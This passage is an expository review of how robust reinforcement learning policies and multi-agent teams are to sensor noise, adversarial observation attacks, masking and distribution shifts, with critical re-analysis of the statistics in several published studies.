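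The paper does not make clear what was disturbed in the partial tests. Its text mentions "a subset of agents or aspects", and an aspect could be some of each agent's readings. The plots' caption refers both to "all the two agents" and to "some of agents". The software's documentation does not resolve this either, as the task table in Robust Gymnasium's *Robust Multi-Agent Tasks* has columns for disturbed states, actions and rewards, but none for partial disturbance.

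The most natural reading is that only one of the two agents received the noise. If so, the smaller drop may only mean that the robot received half as much noise. A fairer comparison could use the standard deviations that Gu and colleagues suggest for team tests, 0.1 and 0.15. Noise of 0.15 on one agent has a total variance of 0.0225 for each pair of corresponding readings, and noise of 0.1 on both has 0.0200. If the drop were still smaller with noise on one agent, that would be some evidence that this robot performs better when the errors are confined to one agent.

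The noise was also present in training, so the undisturbed agent could learn to compensate for its partner. It would not have that chance if its partner's sensors deteriorated only after training, so the result is weak evidence that a team can cope when one member fails.

### One misled agent in StarCraft

Lin and colleagues found the opposite in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a collection of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit, and the team earns reward for damaging and defeating its opponents, up to 20 per battle. On the 2s3z map, each side has two Stalkers and three Zealots. Lin and colleagues trained a team with QMIX and then disturbed the observations of one Stalker.

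Their attack first uses a reinforcement learning algorithm to learn which actions by the Stalker would lower the team's reward the most. Then, at each step of the battle, a second algorithm searches for a small change to the Stalker's observation that makes its network choose the harmful action. This algorithm changes two of the observation's 96 numbers at a time and tries larger changes if small ones fail.

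To find out how much harm the Stalker could do, they first controlled its actions directly for 500 games per method:

| How the Stalker chooses its actions | Mean reward | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Its normal policy | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| The action that its own network rates lowest | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| A policy trained to lower the team's reward | 9.39 | 0% |

Changing only the observations was almost as effective as direct control. It cut the reward to about 9.4, and the team won none of its 100 games. (The paper's abstract gives the normal win rate as 98.9%, not 99.8%.)

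Random actions by the Stalker account for 84% of the largest fall in the table. The team loses mainly because one of its five fighters no longer does its job against an equal opponent, and choosing harmful actions carefully adds relatively little. This makes the team vulnerable to ordinary faults too. But the experiment does not show how the team would do with random noise in the Stalker's readings, because a policy that receives noisy readings does not usually act at random. A simpler way of altering the observations left the team winning 28.7% of its games, far more than when the Stalker acted randomly.

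In the replays, the misled Stalker leaves its team at the start and hides until the others are almost defeated. It then approaches the enemy, usually backs away once the enemy is in sight, and dies as well. Sometimes it lures teammates along. The other four have accurate observations throughout, but they trained with a reliable fifth member and are not prepared to fight five opponents without one. Lin and colleagues suggest training every agent alongside teammates that may turn against it, or having agents estimate each other's action values to spot one that misbehaves.

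*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) later confirmed the weakness. Its attack, which also disturbed one Stalker on 2s3z, lowered both the reward and the win rate of a QMIX team over ten random seeds. The training algorithm also seems to matter. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found both QMIX and MAPPO weak against false observations, but MAPPO less so. The agents act using networks with the same structure in both algorithms, so the paper suggests that the difference may come from the central network used in training.

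### Choosing the critical agents

Lin and colleagues chose their victim in advance. Zhou and Liu instead look for the critical agents, those whose actions have the greatest effect on the team at a given step, and choose them again at every step. Their method first learns to estimate the team's future reward for any joint action, including bad ones. It does this by watching games in which the agents occasionally act at random. It then searches for the agents M and the actions a_M that minimise

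Q(h, a_M, a_rest)

where h is the history of the battle and a_rest the actions of the other agents. The search starts with 400 random combinations of agents and actions, creates new ones by mixing three old ones, and keeps whichever has the lower estimate. Finally, the method alters the chosen agents' observations, by at most 0.1 per reading, to push them towards those actions.

The table shows how often teams trained with QMIX won on four SMAC maps. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for one disturbed agent and the second is for two. The third column gives win rates under uniform random noise, and the fourth gives them under an attack that pushes randomly chosen agents away from their normal actions without planning which actions they take instead.

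| Map | No disturbance | Random noise | Attack on random agents | Attack on critical agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m (eight Marines) | 97% | 100%, 90% | 90%, 42% | 84%, 29% |
| 2s3z | 97% | 100%, 94% | 65%, 13% | 52%, 10% |
| 3s5z | 90% | 94%, 94% | 65%, 13% | 32%, 0% |
| 3s6z | 90% | 90%, 90% | 61%, 6% | 35%, 6% |

Random noise made almost no difference. Zhou and Liu infer that some noise helps the agents because it sometimes raised the win rate, but they ran only 32 games per setting. With that few games, a win rate of 90% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so chance alone could explain the increases. The noise was also small, since uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1 has a standard deviation of only 0.058.

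The evidence for choosing the agents carefully is strongest on 3s5z and 3s6z. With one disturbed agent, the gaps of 33 and 26 points between the last two columns are hard to attribute to chance, while the gaps of 6 and 13 points on the other maps could be due to chance. The choice mattered least on 8m, which makes sense because all eight units are of the same type and more than one of them may be critical at a given moment.

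However, the two attacks also differ in how they choose actions. Zhou and Liu tested another method that is a better comparison because it also plans harmful joint actions, but for randomly chosen agents. With one agent disturbed, QMIX's win rate under this method was 65% on 3s5z and 48% on 3s6z, compared with 32% and 35% under the attack on critical agents. This suggests that the choice of agent matters, at least on 3s5z, although one method may have planned better than the other. Running Zhou and Liu's own attack on random agents would settle the question.

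Which agents are critical may depend more on the battle than on how the team was trained. Zhou and Liu also attacked QMIX teams on 8m, 2s3z and 3s5z using reward estimates learned from a VDN team's games. The attack worked about as well as before in four of the six cases and was weaker in the other two. The team won 48% of its games instead of 32% on 3s5z with one disturbed agent, and 48% instead of 29% on 8m with two.

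The learned adversary that was very effective against single robots performed poorly against teams. Zhou and Liu adapted it to teams by training it with MAPPO, but QMIX teams with one disturbed agent still won between 84% and 97% of their games. They attribute this to the number of possible joint observations, which grows exponentially with the size of the team. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because it was trained on whole teams but then had to disturb only one or two agents, which changed at every step. The high win rates are therefore evidence that the adversary searched poorly rather than that the teams are robust.

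On 2s3z, Zhou and Liu's team of agents still won 52% of its games when one critical agent was attacked, whereas Lin and colleagues' team won none when a fixed agent was attacked. The total size of the changes was probably similar. Lin and colleagues changed the 96 numbers by a combined 8.3 on average, and changing each by 0.1 would total 9.6. But they could make large changes to a few readings of one agent at every step, while Zhou and Liu had to spread small changes over the readings and often over several agents. The two teams of agents were also trained separately, so the comparison is rough.

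### Masking what a team sees

When a tester hides something from a team, the effect depends on whether any agent can still see it. Suppose five agents can see an enemy. If the tester hides it from all five, the team loses the information. Hiding it from only four removes almost as many readings, but in a good team the fifth agent could still warn the others, or they could infer the danger from the way that agent moves.

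Information may not matter much in a task that always unfolds the same way. *SMACv2* (2022) found that the original SMAC has too little randomness and too little meaningful partial observability. If a battle always starts alike, agents can partly follow a memorised plan, which may be another reason why random noise hardly affected Zhou and Liu's teams. The new version varies the unit types and starting positions, and algorithms that did very well on the original struggled to reach high win rates. It also adds a setting with extended partial observability, where tests of existing algorithms showed that missing information contributes significantly to the difficulty.

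Akin, Sethi and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Cooperation*, built a task in which two agents have to reach a beacon in a maze and neither can succeed alone. The first agent sees the walls but not the beacon. The second cannot see but hears a sound that depends on the beacon's distance and direction. The team earns 1 point if both get within half a metre of the beacon at the same time and loses 0.01 for every step. The agents learn with MAPPO inside a world model that combines both agents' observations.

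After training, Akin and colleagues replaced the second agent's audio with zeros at a random half of the steps. The full model's success rate, averaged over ten random seeds, fell from 91.4% to 85.2%, while a baseline's fell from 82.1% to 30.9%. Versions trained without any audio never succeeded, so the sound is essential, but the full model did nearly as well with half of it. If the silent steps were independent of each other, the gaps lasted only two steps on average, in episodes of up to 500 steps.

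Akin and colleagues credit the model's recurrent memory, which keeps an estimate of the beacon's position while the audio is silent. But the baseline has the same memory, so memory cannot explain the difference between the two systems. They differ only in how they combine the agents' observations. The baseline joins them into one long vector, whereas the full model weights each agent according to the situation. The full model could in principle learn to give less weight to an agent whose audio has gone silent, but Akin and colleagues show the weights only for an ordinary successful episode.

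It is also unclear whether this experiment tested a team. According to the paper, each agent acts on its own observations at test time and the agents send no messages. The first agent can neither see nor hear the beacon, so it would have no way of knowing where the beacon is, yet the team reached it in more than nine episodes out of ten. Perhaps the tested system combined both agents' observations at every step, in which case the result is about a single controller that loses one of its two sensors. There is also reason to be cautious about the paper's scholarship, since the work it cites on unreliable real-world sensors is about mislabelled facial expressions.

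### Independent noise with related effects

Li (2026), in *SIGMA*, added independent Gaussian noise to every agent's observations in two SMAC battles, five Marines against six and eight against nine. Li wanted to know whether the effects of the noise are also independent.

Li measured the effect of noise on each agent at each step by calculating the agent's action values twice from the same state and memory, once with the clean observation and once with a noisy one, and taking the size of the change relative to the clean values. An algorithm sorted the agents into groups with similar observations. The effects were more strongly correlated between agents in the same group than between agents in different groups, with averages of 0.308 and 0.076 in the smaller battle and 0.346 and 0.265 in the larger one. This difference disappeared when agents were grouped at random. Some groups were also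 much more sensitive to noise than others.

One explanation is that agents in similar situations are sensitive to noise at the same moments. Two Marines facing the same enemy may both be close to the point where retreating becomes better than shooting, so a small error changes either one's values a lot. This explanation doesn't require the agents to affect each other, and the noise in this measurement has no time to spread through actions or later states, because both calculations start from the same point.

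The other explanation is the design of Li's method, SIGMA, which averages information within each group and gives the result to every member. Li probably measured the effects on a SIGMA team, in which case this sharing would itself cause some correlation. For example, if four agents have independent errors, and each agent's value depends equally on its own error and on the average of all four, the errors in their values have a correlation of 3/7, or 0.43. Li correlates the sizes of the effects without their signs, which would lower the figure to roughly 0.2. Repeating the measurement on a QMIX team, whose agents share nothing while they play, would show how much correlation remains without this sharing.

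The sharing may still be useful. The table shows the percentage of games won at each noise level, including results for HYGMA, an earlier method that also groups the agents.

| Battle | Method | No noise | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.5 | σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 against 6 | QMIX | 80 | 36 | 40 | 12 |
| 5 against 6 | HYGMA | 97 | 89 | 83 | 0.3 |
| 5 against 6 | SIGMA | 96 | 94 | 90 | 66 |
| 8 against 9 | QMIX | 83 | 82 | 66 | 16 |
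| 8 against 9 | HYGMA | 98 | 88 | 78 | 24 |
| 8 against 9 | SIGMA | 97 | 95 | 92 | 94 |

Each figure comes from a single training run, and Li calls the results preliminary. Some irregularities, such as QMIX doing better at 2.5 than at 1.5 in the smaller battle, are probably variation between runs. SIGMA's lead at the highest noise level is harder to explain this way because it is so large, but the comparison is uneven. SIGMA's agents pool their observations during the game, so they have more information to average than QMIX's agents, which act alone.

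A 94% win rate is surprising with that much noise. Lin and colleagues describe SMAC observations as numbers between −1 and 1. If Li's have the same scale, noise of 5 is much larger than the observations themselves, and averaging the readings of eight agents would still leave noise of 1.8. The agents may also be getting information from the list of available actions that each one receives. In SMAC, a unit can attack an enemy only when that enemy is within range. Li kept this list the same in the clean and noisy calculations. If the list was also accurate during the games, every agent could tell which enemies were in range however noisy its observations were. A tester who wants to blind an agent in SMAC therefore has to disturb the list as well.

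## Whether robustness to one disturbance carries over to another

Withstanding noise in a test does not show that a policy is robust in general, because the next disturbance may differ from the tested one in its size, its kind or the agents it affects. People often draw that broader conclusion anyway, because no one can test every disturbance.

A cart policy that averages its position readings handles independent noise but not an offset. The size of the disturbance also matters. A policy that keeps the cart within 10 cm of the mark despite reading errors of 5 cm may fail when the errors reach 15 cm, and a policy trained on very noisy readings may do worse with cleaner ones.

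"Carrying over" can also mean two different things, as these invented scores show:

| | Clean return | Return with noise | Return with an offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1,000 | 900 | 90 |
| Policy B | 2,000 | 1,800 | 180 |
| Policy C | 3,000 | 2,700 | 270 |

The returns under noise and under an offset have a correlation of 1, so either test can be used to find the best policy. However, every policy keeps 90% of its return under noise and only 9% under the offset. When two tests are highly correlated, policies rank similarly on both, but they may still fail the second.

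### Robustness and resilience in teams

Simin Li, Zihao Mao and colleagues examined this question for teams of agents in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained every team without disturbances, then measured its performance while a disturbance acted and its recovery after the disturbance stopped. They call these robustness and resilience:

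J_robust(π) = E_{u∼U} E_{s₀∼ρ₀} E_{π,u} [ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

J_resilience(π) = E_{u∼U} E_{sᵤ∼ρᵤ} E_π [ Σ_{t≥tᵤ} γᵗ rₜ ]

Here u is a disturbance drawn from the set U. For robustness, the episode starts in an ordinary state s₀ and the disturbance acts throughout. For resilience, the episode starts at time tᵤ in a state sᵤ caused by the disturbance, and continues without disturbance. The policy π stays fixed in both cases.

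Suppose an offset in the position reading drives the cart 80 cm from the mark. Robustness is the reward the policy earns while the offset lasts, and resilience is the reward it earns after the readings are correct again, starting from 80 cm away. A policy could score badly on robustness but well on resilience if it returns to the mark quickly once the readings are correct.

The two measures are partly linked, because how a policy handles the disturbance determines where its recovery starts. If one policy lets the cart drift 80 cm and another only 20 cm, the second has an easier recovery. Starting both policies from the same set of disturbed states would compare their ability to recover more fairly.

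Li, Mao and colleagues give two examples with pairs of drones. In one, small errors in both drones' observations kept them from holding their positions precisely, but they reached their goals normally once the errors stopped. In the other, the drones coped with extra obstacles but flew badly in the recovery test, which started them unusually close to the goal. One accelerated too fast, overshot and had to turn back. The starting state was unfamiliar rather than difficult, so the poor result may reflect a gap in training more than an inability to recover from harm. (The appendix swaps the headings of these two examples, but its descriptions are clear.)

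### The 82,620 experiments

The experiments used MAPPO, HAPPO and MADDPG. MAPPO also appeared in the earlier team tests. HAPPO is a related method that updates the agents one after another and gives each its own policy. MADDPG trains each agent to output a specific action and explores by adding noise to that action.

The 18 tasks consisted of six with a pair of robot hands, six with drones, three in traffic control and three in controlling the voltage of a power network. All of them ran in simulation. The 13 disturbances were:

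| What changes | Varieties | Scope and budget |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Gaussian noise, errors chosen to change the current action most, errors from a learned adversary | All agents with a budget of 0.1, or one agent with 0.2 |
| Actions | Random actions, the worst action at each step, actions from a learned harmful policy | All agents with probability 0.1, or one agent with 0.2 |
| Environment | Random changes to quantities such as speed or obstacle size | The whole team |

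Each team had 27 evaluations: one without disturbance, 13 for robustness and 13 for resilience. With 5 random seeds, 18 tasks and 34 configurations of the training settings, this gives

5 × 27 × 18 × 34 = 82,620

These are evaluations, and there are far fewer trained teams. Without the factor of 27, the product is 3,060. That product has no separate factor for the three algorithms, so there would be three times as many teams if each algorithm used all 34 configurations.

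The environment test is also scored differently from the others. It takes the worst of 50 episodes with random settings, while the formula for robustness takes an average. Some of the settings, such as the penalty for a collision between drones, alter the reward itself, and changing that penalty changes a team's score without making the flight harder.

### When clean performance predicts robustness

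Li, Mao and colleagues found that the simplest approach to robustness, training the best possible team in undisturbed conditions, works for mild disturbances. Teams with higher returns without disturbance tended to have higher returns under disturbance, but the correlation weakened as the disturbance did more damage.

The reported values, r = 0.85 for robustness and r = 0.76 for resilience, measure how closely the strength of the correlation followed the severity of the disturbance. The 0.85 is therefore not the correlation between clean returns and robustness.

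Part of this pattern may be a floor effect. A disturbance severe enough to ruin every team's performance leaves them all with similar, very low scores. The remaining differences are largely chance, so neither clean performance nor anything else can predict them.

Failed training runs can instead raise the correlation. Suppose 30 teams learn a task and four do not. The successful teams average 900 without disturbance and 600 with it, with standard deviations of 50, and their two scores are uncorrelated. The four failed teams score zero in both tests because they never learned the task. Across all 34 teams, the correlation is 0.96.

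Some of the 34 configurations, such as a learning rate ten times the default, may well have failed on some tasks. A high correlation across all 34 would then help in avoiding bad configurations but might not help in choosing among good ones. Repeating the analysis with only the teams that learned each task would show how much predictive value remains.

The algorithms did not differ significantly in overall robustness or resilience, but MADDPG coped better with disturbed actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO coped better with disturbed observations. A tester who used only one kind of disturbance would therefore recommend a different algorithm depending on which kind they used.

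The explanation for MADDPG's robustness to disturbed actions is convincing. MADDPG adds noise to its actions throughout training, so each agent gets practice handling small errors in its own and its teammates' actions. MAPPO and HAPPO explore at first but tend to become more predictable as they learn. Li, Mao and colleagues credit the central critic in MAPPO and HAPPO for their robustness to disturbed observations. This is less convincing because MADDPG also has a central critic.

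### Are single-agent and all-agent robustness uncorrelated?

Li, Mao and colleagues also calculated the correlation between teams' performance under each pair of disturbances. The correlation would be high if, for example, teams that did well under Gaussian noise also did well under random actions. The researchers conclude that robustness to disturbances of one agent and robustness to disturbances of all agents are "uncorrelated", and that neither carries over to the other.

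Their evidence is an analysis of variance, which tests whether groups have different averages. Here, the values in each group are correlations. Suppose pairs of disturbances with the same scope have an average correlation of 0.8, and pairs with different scopes average 0.6. This difference could be highly significant in an analysis of variance, but 0.6 is far from zero. To show that two kinds of robustness are uncorrelated, they would have to show that the correlation between them is close to zero.

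The reported statistics also make it possible to calculate how much the grouping explains. An analysis of variance produces a number F, with degrees of freedom d₁ and d₂, and the share of the variation that lies between the groups is

d₁F / (d₁F + d₂)

For robustness, agent scope explains about 3% of the variation in the correlations (F(1, 142) = 4.36, and 4.36/(4.36 + 142) ≈ 0.03).

| Grouping | Measure | Reported F | Share explained | Approximate F if each pair counts once |
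|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation, action or environment | Robustness | 9.53 | 11% | 4.7 |
| Observation, action or environment | Resilience | 14.51 | 16% | 7.1 |
| One agent or all agents | Robustness | 4.36 | 3% | 2.1 |
| One agent or all agents | Resilience | 7.00 | 5% | 3.5 |

The degrees of freedom imply 156 correlations in the comparison of kinds and 144 in the comparison of scopes. But 13 disturbances form only 78 different pairs, and the 12 left without the environment test form only 66. The analysis therefore probably counted each pair twice, once in each order, which adds no information but makes the result look more certain.

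If each pair is counted once, significance at the 5% level would require F to exceed about 3.1 for the comparison of kinds and 4.0 for the comparison of scopes. Only the differences between kinds would be significant. Even with this correction, the test is too lenient, because each disturbance appears in many pairs and so the correlations are not independent.

The 144 values also match a full 12 by 12 grid, which would include the correlation of each disturbance with itself. Those 12 values are always 1, and they would all fall in the same-scope group. If every other correlation were 0.5, they would raise that group's average to 0.58 and create a false difference between the groups. A better test would shuffle the labels "one agent" and "all agents" among the 12 disturbances many times and count how often the shuffled labels produce a difference at least as large as the observed one.

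The tests of one agent used an error budget of 0.2 and the tests of all agents used 0.1, so any difference between the scopes could come from the size of the errors. If the budget is the standard deviation of the noise, adding noise to both robot hands in a pair produces half the total variance of adding it to only one. In the largest power network, which has 38 agents, adding noise to all of them produces 9.5 times the total variance of adding it to one. Testing each scope with both budgets would separate the effect of scope from the effect of error size.

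None of this shows that robustness carries over between agent scopes. The StarCraft experiments with a single disturbed unit suggest that a team can withstand small errors in every agent and still fail when one important agent goes badly wrong. The analysis gives reasonable evidence that robustness carries over less well between kinds of disturbance than within them, and weak evidence that the same is true of agent scopes.

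### How training settings affect robustness

In 9 of the 18 tasks, hyperparameters (the training settings a researcher chooses in advance) affected performance more than the choice between MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO did. Comparing algorithms at a single configuration can therefore mislead readers about which one is more robust.

Averaged over the tasks, several changes improved clean performance, robustness and resilience together:

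- A higher learning rate for the critic than for the policy.
- Leaky ReLU in place of ReLU, two functions that determine how strongly a network's units respond to their input. A ReLU unit outputs zero for every negative input, while a leaky one still responds slightly.
- More exploration during training, for MAPPO and HAPPO.
- Turning off two common techniques, GAE and PopArt. GAE smooths the estimates of how good each action was, and PopArt rescales the values that the critic has to predict.

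Parameter sharing, in which all agents use the same network, lowered all three on average. Li, Mao and colleagues suggest that sharing keeps agents from learning specialised roles and makes the policy more vulnerable when a disturbance affects teammates. Sharing helped in the traffic tasks, where the agents have similar jobs, so they recommend it for teams of similar agents. Extra tests of MAPPO on standard benchmarks fit this advice. Sharing raised returns by 61% and 14% in two StarCraft battles, but returns were 41% higher with separate networks on Ant and 47% higher on HalfCheetah, where several agents control one simulated body. These tests report a single return for each setting and don't compare disturbances, so they are evidence about learning rather than robustness.

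The average effect of parameter sharing is also less certain than one would expect from its p-value below 0.001. That test used 162 pairs of scores, which matches 18 tasks × 3 algorithms × 3 measures. The three measures come from the same teams, so they are not independent. According to the paper's appendix, HAPPO does not support parameter sharing, which would leave only two algorithms to compare.

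Early stopping shows most clearly why the choice of test disturbances matters. At regular intervals during training, the researchers measured each team's clean performance, robustness and resilience, and kept the version with the highest total. This raised robustness by 13.6% on average compared with keeping the last version. But they used the same disturbances to select the version and to measure the improvement. A stricter test would use some of the disturbances for selection and the rest for evaluation.

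The same caution applies to the best combination of settings for each task, which raised clean performance by 53%, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60%. Some of this gain comes from choosing the combination after seeing the results. In a fairer check, the researchers applied the chosen settings to ERNIE, a method designed to make teams robust, and the same three measures rose by 89%, 66% and 83%. The settings carried over to another training method, but this check does not show whether they would help against a new kind of disturbance.

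### Sorting disturbances by what changed

In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) propose a way to describe exactly what a robustness test covers. They write one step of interaction as a product of five probabilities:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

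Each factor corresponds to a component that a tester can change:

| Component | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Starting state, p(s) at the start of an episode | Objects with different colours, or a new road layout |
| Observation, p(o \| s) | A moved camera, sensor noise or a mask |
| Execution of the policy, p(a \| s, o) | Rounding the network's outputs to save memory |
| Dynamics, p(s′ \| s, a) | Moving lights, or a different robot arm |
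| Reward, p(r \| s, a, s′) | A smaller penalty for hitting an obstacle |

They also record whether the change happens between training and evaluation, as in a test-only disturbance, or while the agent is still learning.

A reanalysis of results from RL-ViGen, a benchmark for policies that act on images, tested whether robustness carries over between components. One set of tasks uses Adroit, a simulated robot hand. The table gives success rates for four methods of training such policies, including rates under the hard versions of two other changes.

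| Method | Original scene | Camera moved, easy | Camera moved, hard | New colours, hard | Moving background, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 86% | 71% | 16% | 60% | 56% |
| SGQN | 89% | 73% | 51% | 32% | 32% |
| SRM | 67% | 61% | 13% | 37% | 34% |
| VRL3 | 90% | 61% | 22% | 0% | 1% |

The easy camera change affected the two methods about equally, with PIE-G losing 17% of its original success rate and SGQN losing 18%. With the hard camera change, PIE-G lost 81% and SGQN lost 43%. But PIE-G did much better than SGQN when the colours changed or the background moved. A plausible reason is that PIE-G uses a network already trained on ordinary photographs. Such a network may recognise an object in a new colour, but moving the camera also changes where everything appears in the image.

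Robustness did not always carry over between disturbances to the same component either. In the driving simulator CARLA, the method SVEA scored about 90 in training and 98 under mildly different weather and lighting, but it scored 22 under the hardest weather and 3 on new road layouts. Wibowo and colleagues classify all of these changes under one component, the starting state.

Wibowo and colleagues read the original success rates off published learning curves, so these percentages are approximate, and the half-point difference between PIE-G and SGQN under the easy camera change is not meaningful. PIE-G's drop from 71% to 16% is too large to be explained by errors in reading a graph. The labels "easy" and "hard" also have no common scale, so a hard colour change may be milder than a hard camera change.

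A separate experiment changed each of the five components in a small grid world after 250 of 400 episodes, while the agents continued to learn. Scores range from 0 to 1 and reward both high performance after the change and fast recovery. DQN scored 0.84 when obstacles began to move but 0.53 when its view shifted by one cell in each direction. PPO did worse with the moving obstacles (0.39) than with the shifted view (0.73). Recovery here means adapting to a lasting change through further learning, whereas resilience in the team experiments means recovering with a fixed policy after the disturbance has ended.

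The grid-world results are weak evidence of how well the agents performed before they could adapt. The success rate is a moving average over 50 episodes, so the first episode after the change can move it by at most 2 percentage points. PPO was also still improving at the time of the change, when its success rate was 73%, compared with 96% for DQN, so some of its apparent recovery may be ordinary learning.

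### Training against one kind of disturbance

If a policy learned general caution from one disturbance, training against that disturbance should help with others. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, tested this for robot policies that receive camera images and a written instruction. These policies learn from demonstrations instead of reward. The researchers trained versions of one policy, π₀, against worst-case errors in its actions, against disturbed inputs, or against both. Averaging the success rates that they report for each type of disturbance gives:

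| Trained against | Five action disturbances | Six image disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 44.5% | 62.6% |
| Errors in actions | 52.8% | 62.0% |
| Disturbed inputs | 48.5% | 87.0% |
| Both | 53.3% | 90.0% |

Guo and colleagues argue that making a policy robust to one kind of disturbance can also help with others. They note that training against action errors alone raised success with dead pixels from 21% to 41%. But it also lowered success with a shifted image from 75% to 63%, and the average over all six image disturbances did not improve. Training against disturbed inputs raised success by 24 percentage points on image disturbances and by 4 points on action errors. A separate defence that repaints distracting parts of the image raised success by 4 points on image disturbances and did not improve it on the other kinds.

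Training against worst-case errors can make a policy worse at handling ordinary ones. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, found that Atari policies trained against worst-case pixel changes were more vulnerable than normally trained policies to several simple image changes, including altered brightness, blur and small rotations. Such changes can greatly reduce a policy's score even when they are hard to notice. In BankHeist, rotating the screen by 1.4 degrees removed almost all of a policy's score.

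This does not contradict a true worst-case guarantee, which covers only disturbances within the budget. Shifting an image by one pixel can turn a dark pixel at the edge of an object bright. Such a change is far larger than the small change per pixel that these defences allow for, even though the picture looks nearly the same to a person.

Whether robustness carries over to a new task is a separate question from whether it carries over to a new disturbance. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) trained a robot policy on eight tasks with ten demonstrations each, then tested it on other tasks with the same five families of disturbance. The policy scored 92% when the robot started in a different state and 73% when the receiving object was in a different position, but 21% when the camera's calibration changed. Changing the camera alters the relation between what the policy sees and how it should move, which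 may be harder to learn from a few demonstrations.

### The case for broader claims

Some robustness carries over from one disturbance to another. When Li, Mao and colleagues changed the environment, clean performance correlated with robustness at more than 0.88 and with resilience at more than 0.95. Correlations were also higher between disturbances of the same kind than between different kinds. A policy that has learned a task thoroughly has probably visited more states and can correct more mistakes, whatever caused them.

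*Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) found that robustness partly carried over in agents that learn from stored data. Its method was less robust to changes to the robot's body, which were absent from its training data, but still did better than two rival methods, which lost 62% and 79% of their performance.

Results like these justify using one test to narrow down a long list of policies, but they don't reliably predict how a particular policy will do on another test. With a correlation of 0.88, a prediction's typical error is √(1 − 0.88²), or 47%, of the original spread between policies. With a correlation of 0.6, it is 80%. A tester could therefore discard the weakest of 34 configurations after a clean evaluation and a few mild disturbances, then run the full set of tests on the few that remain.

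Wibowo and colleagues recommend limiting the final claim of robustness to the conditions tested, and naming the component, the specific change and whether the agent was still learning. For disturbed observations, naming the component is too broad, because noise, offsets and masks all change p(o | s). The claim also needs to state the size of the disturbance, when it occurs and which agents it affects.

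One of Zhou and Liu's StarCraft teams hardly suffered from random noise of up to 0.1 per reading but lost every game when an adversary chose the errors, so it would be wrong to call that team robust to errors of up to 0.1.
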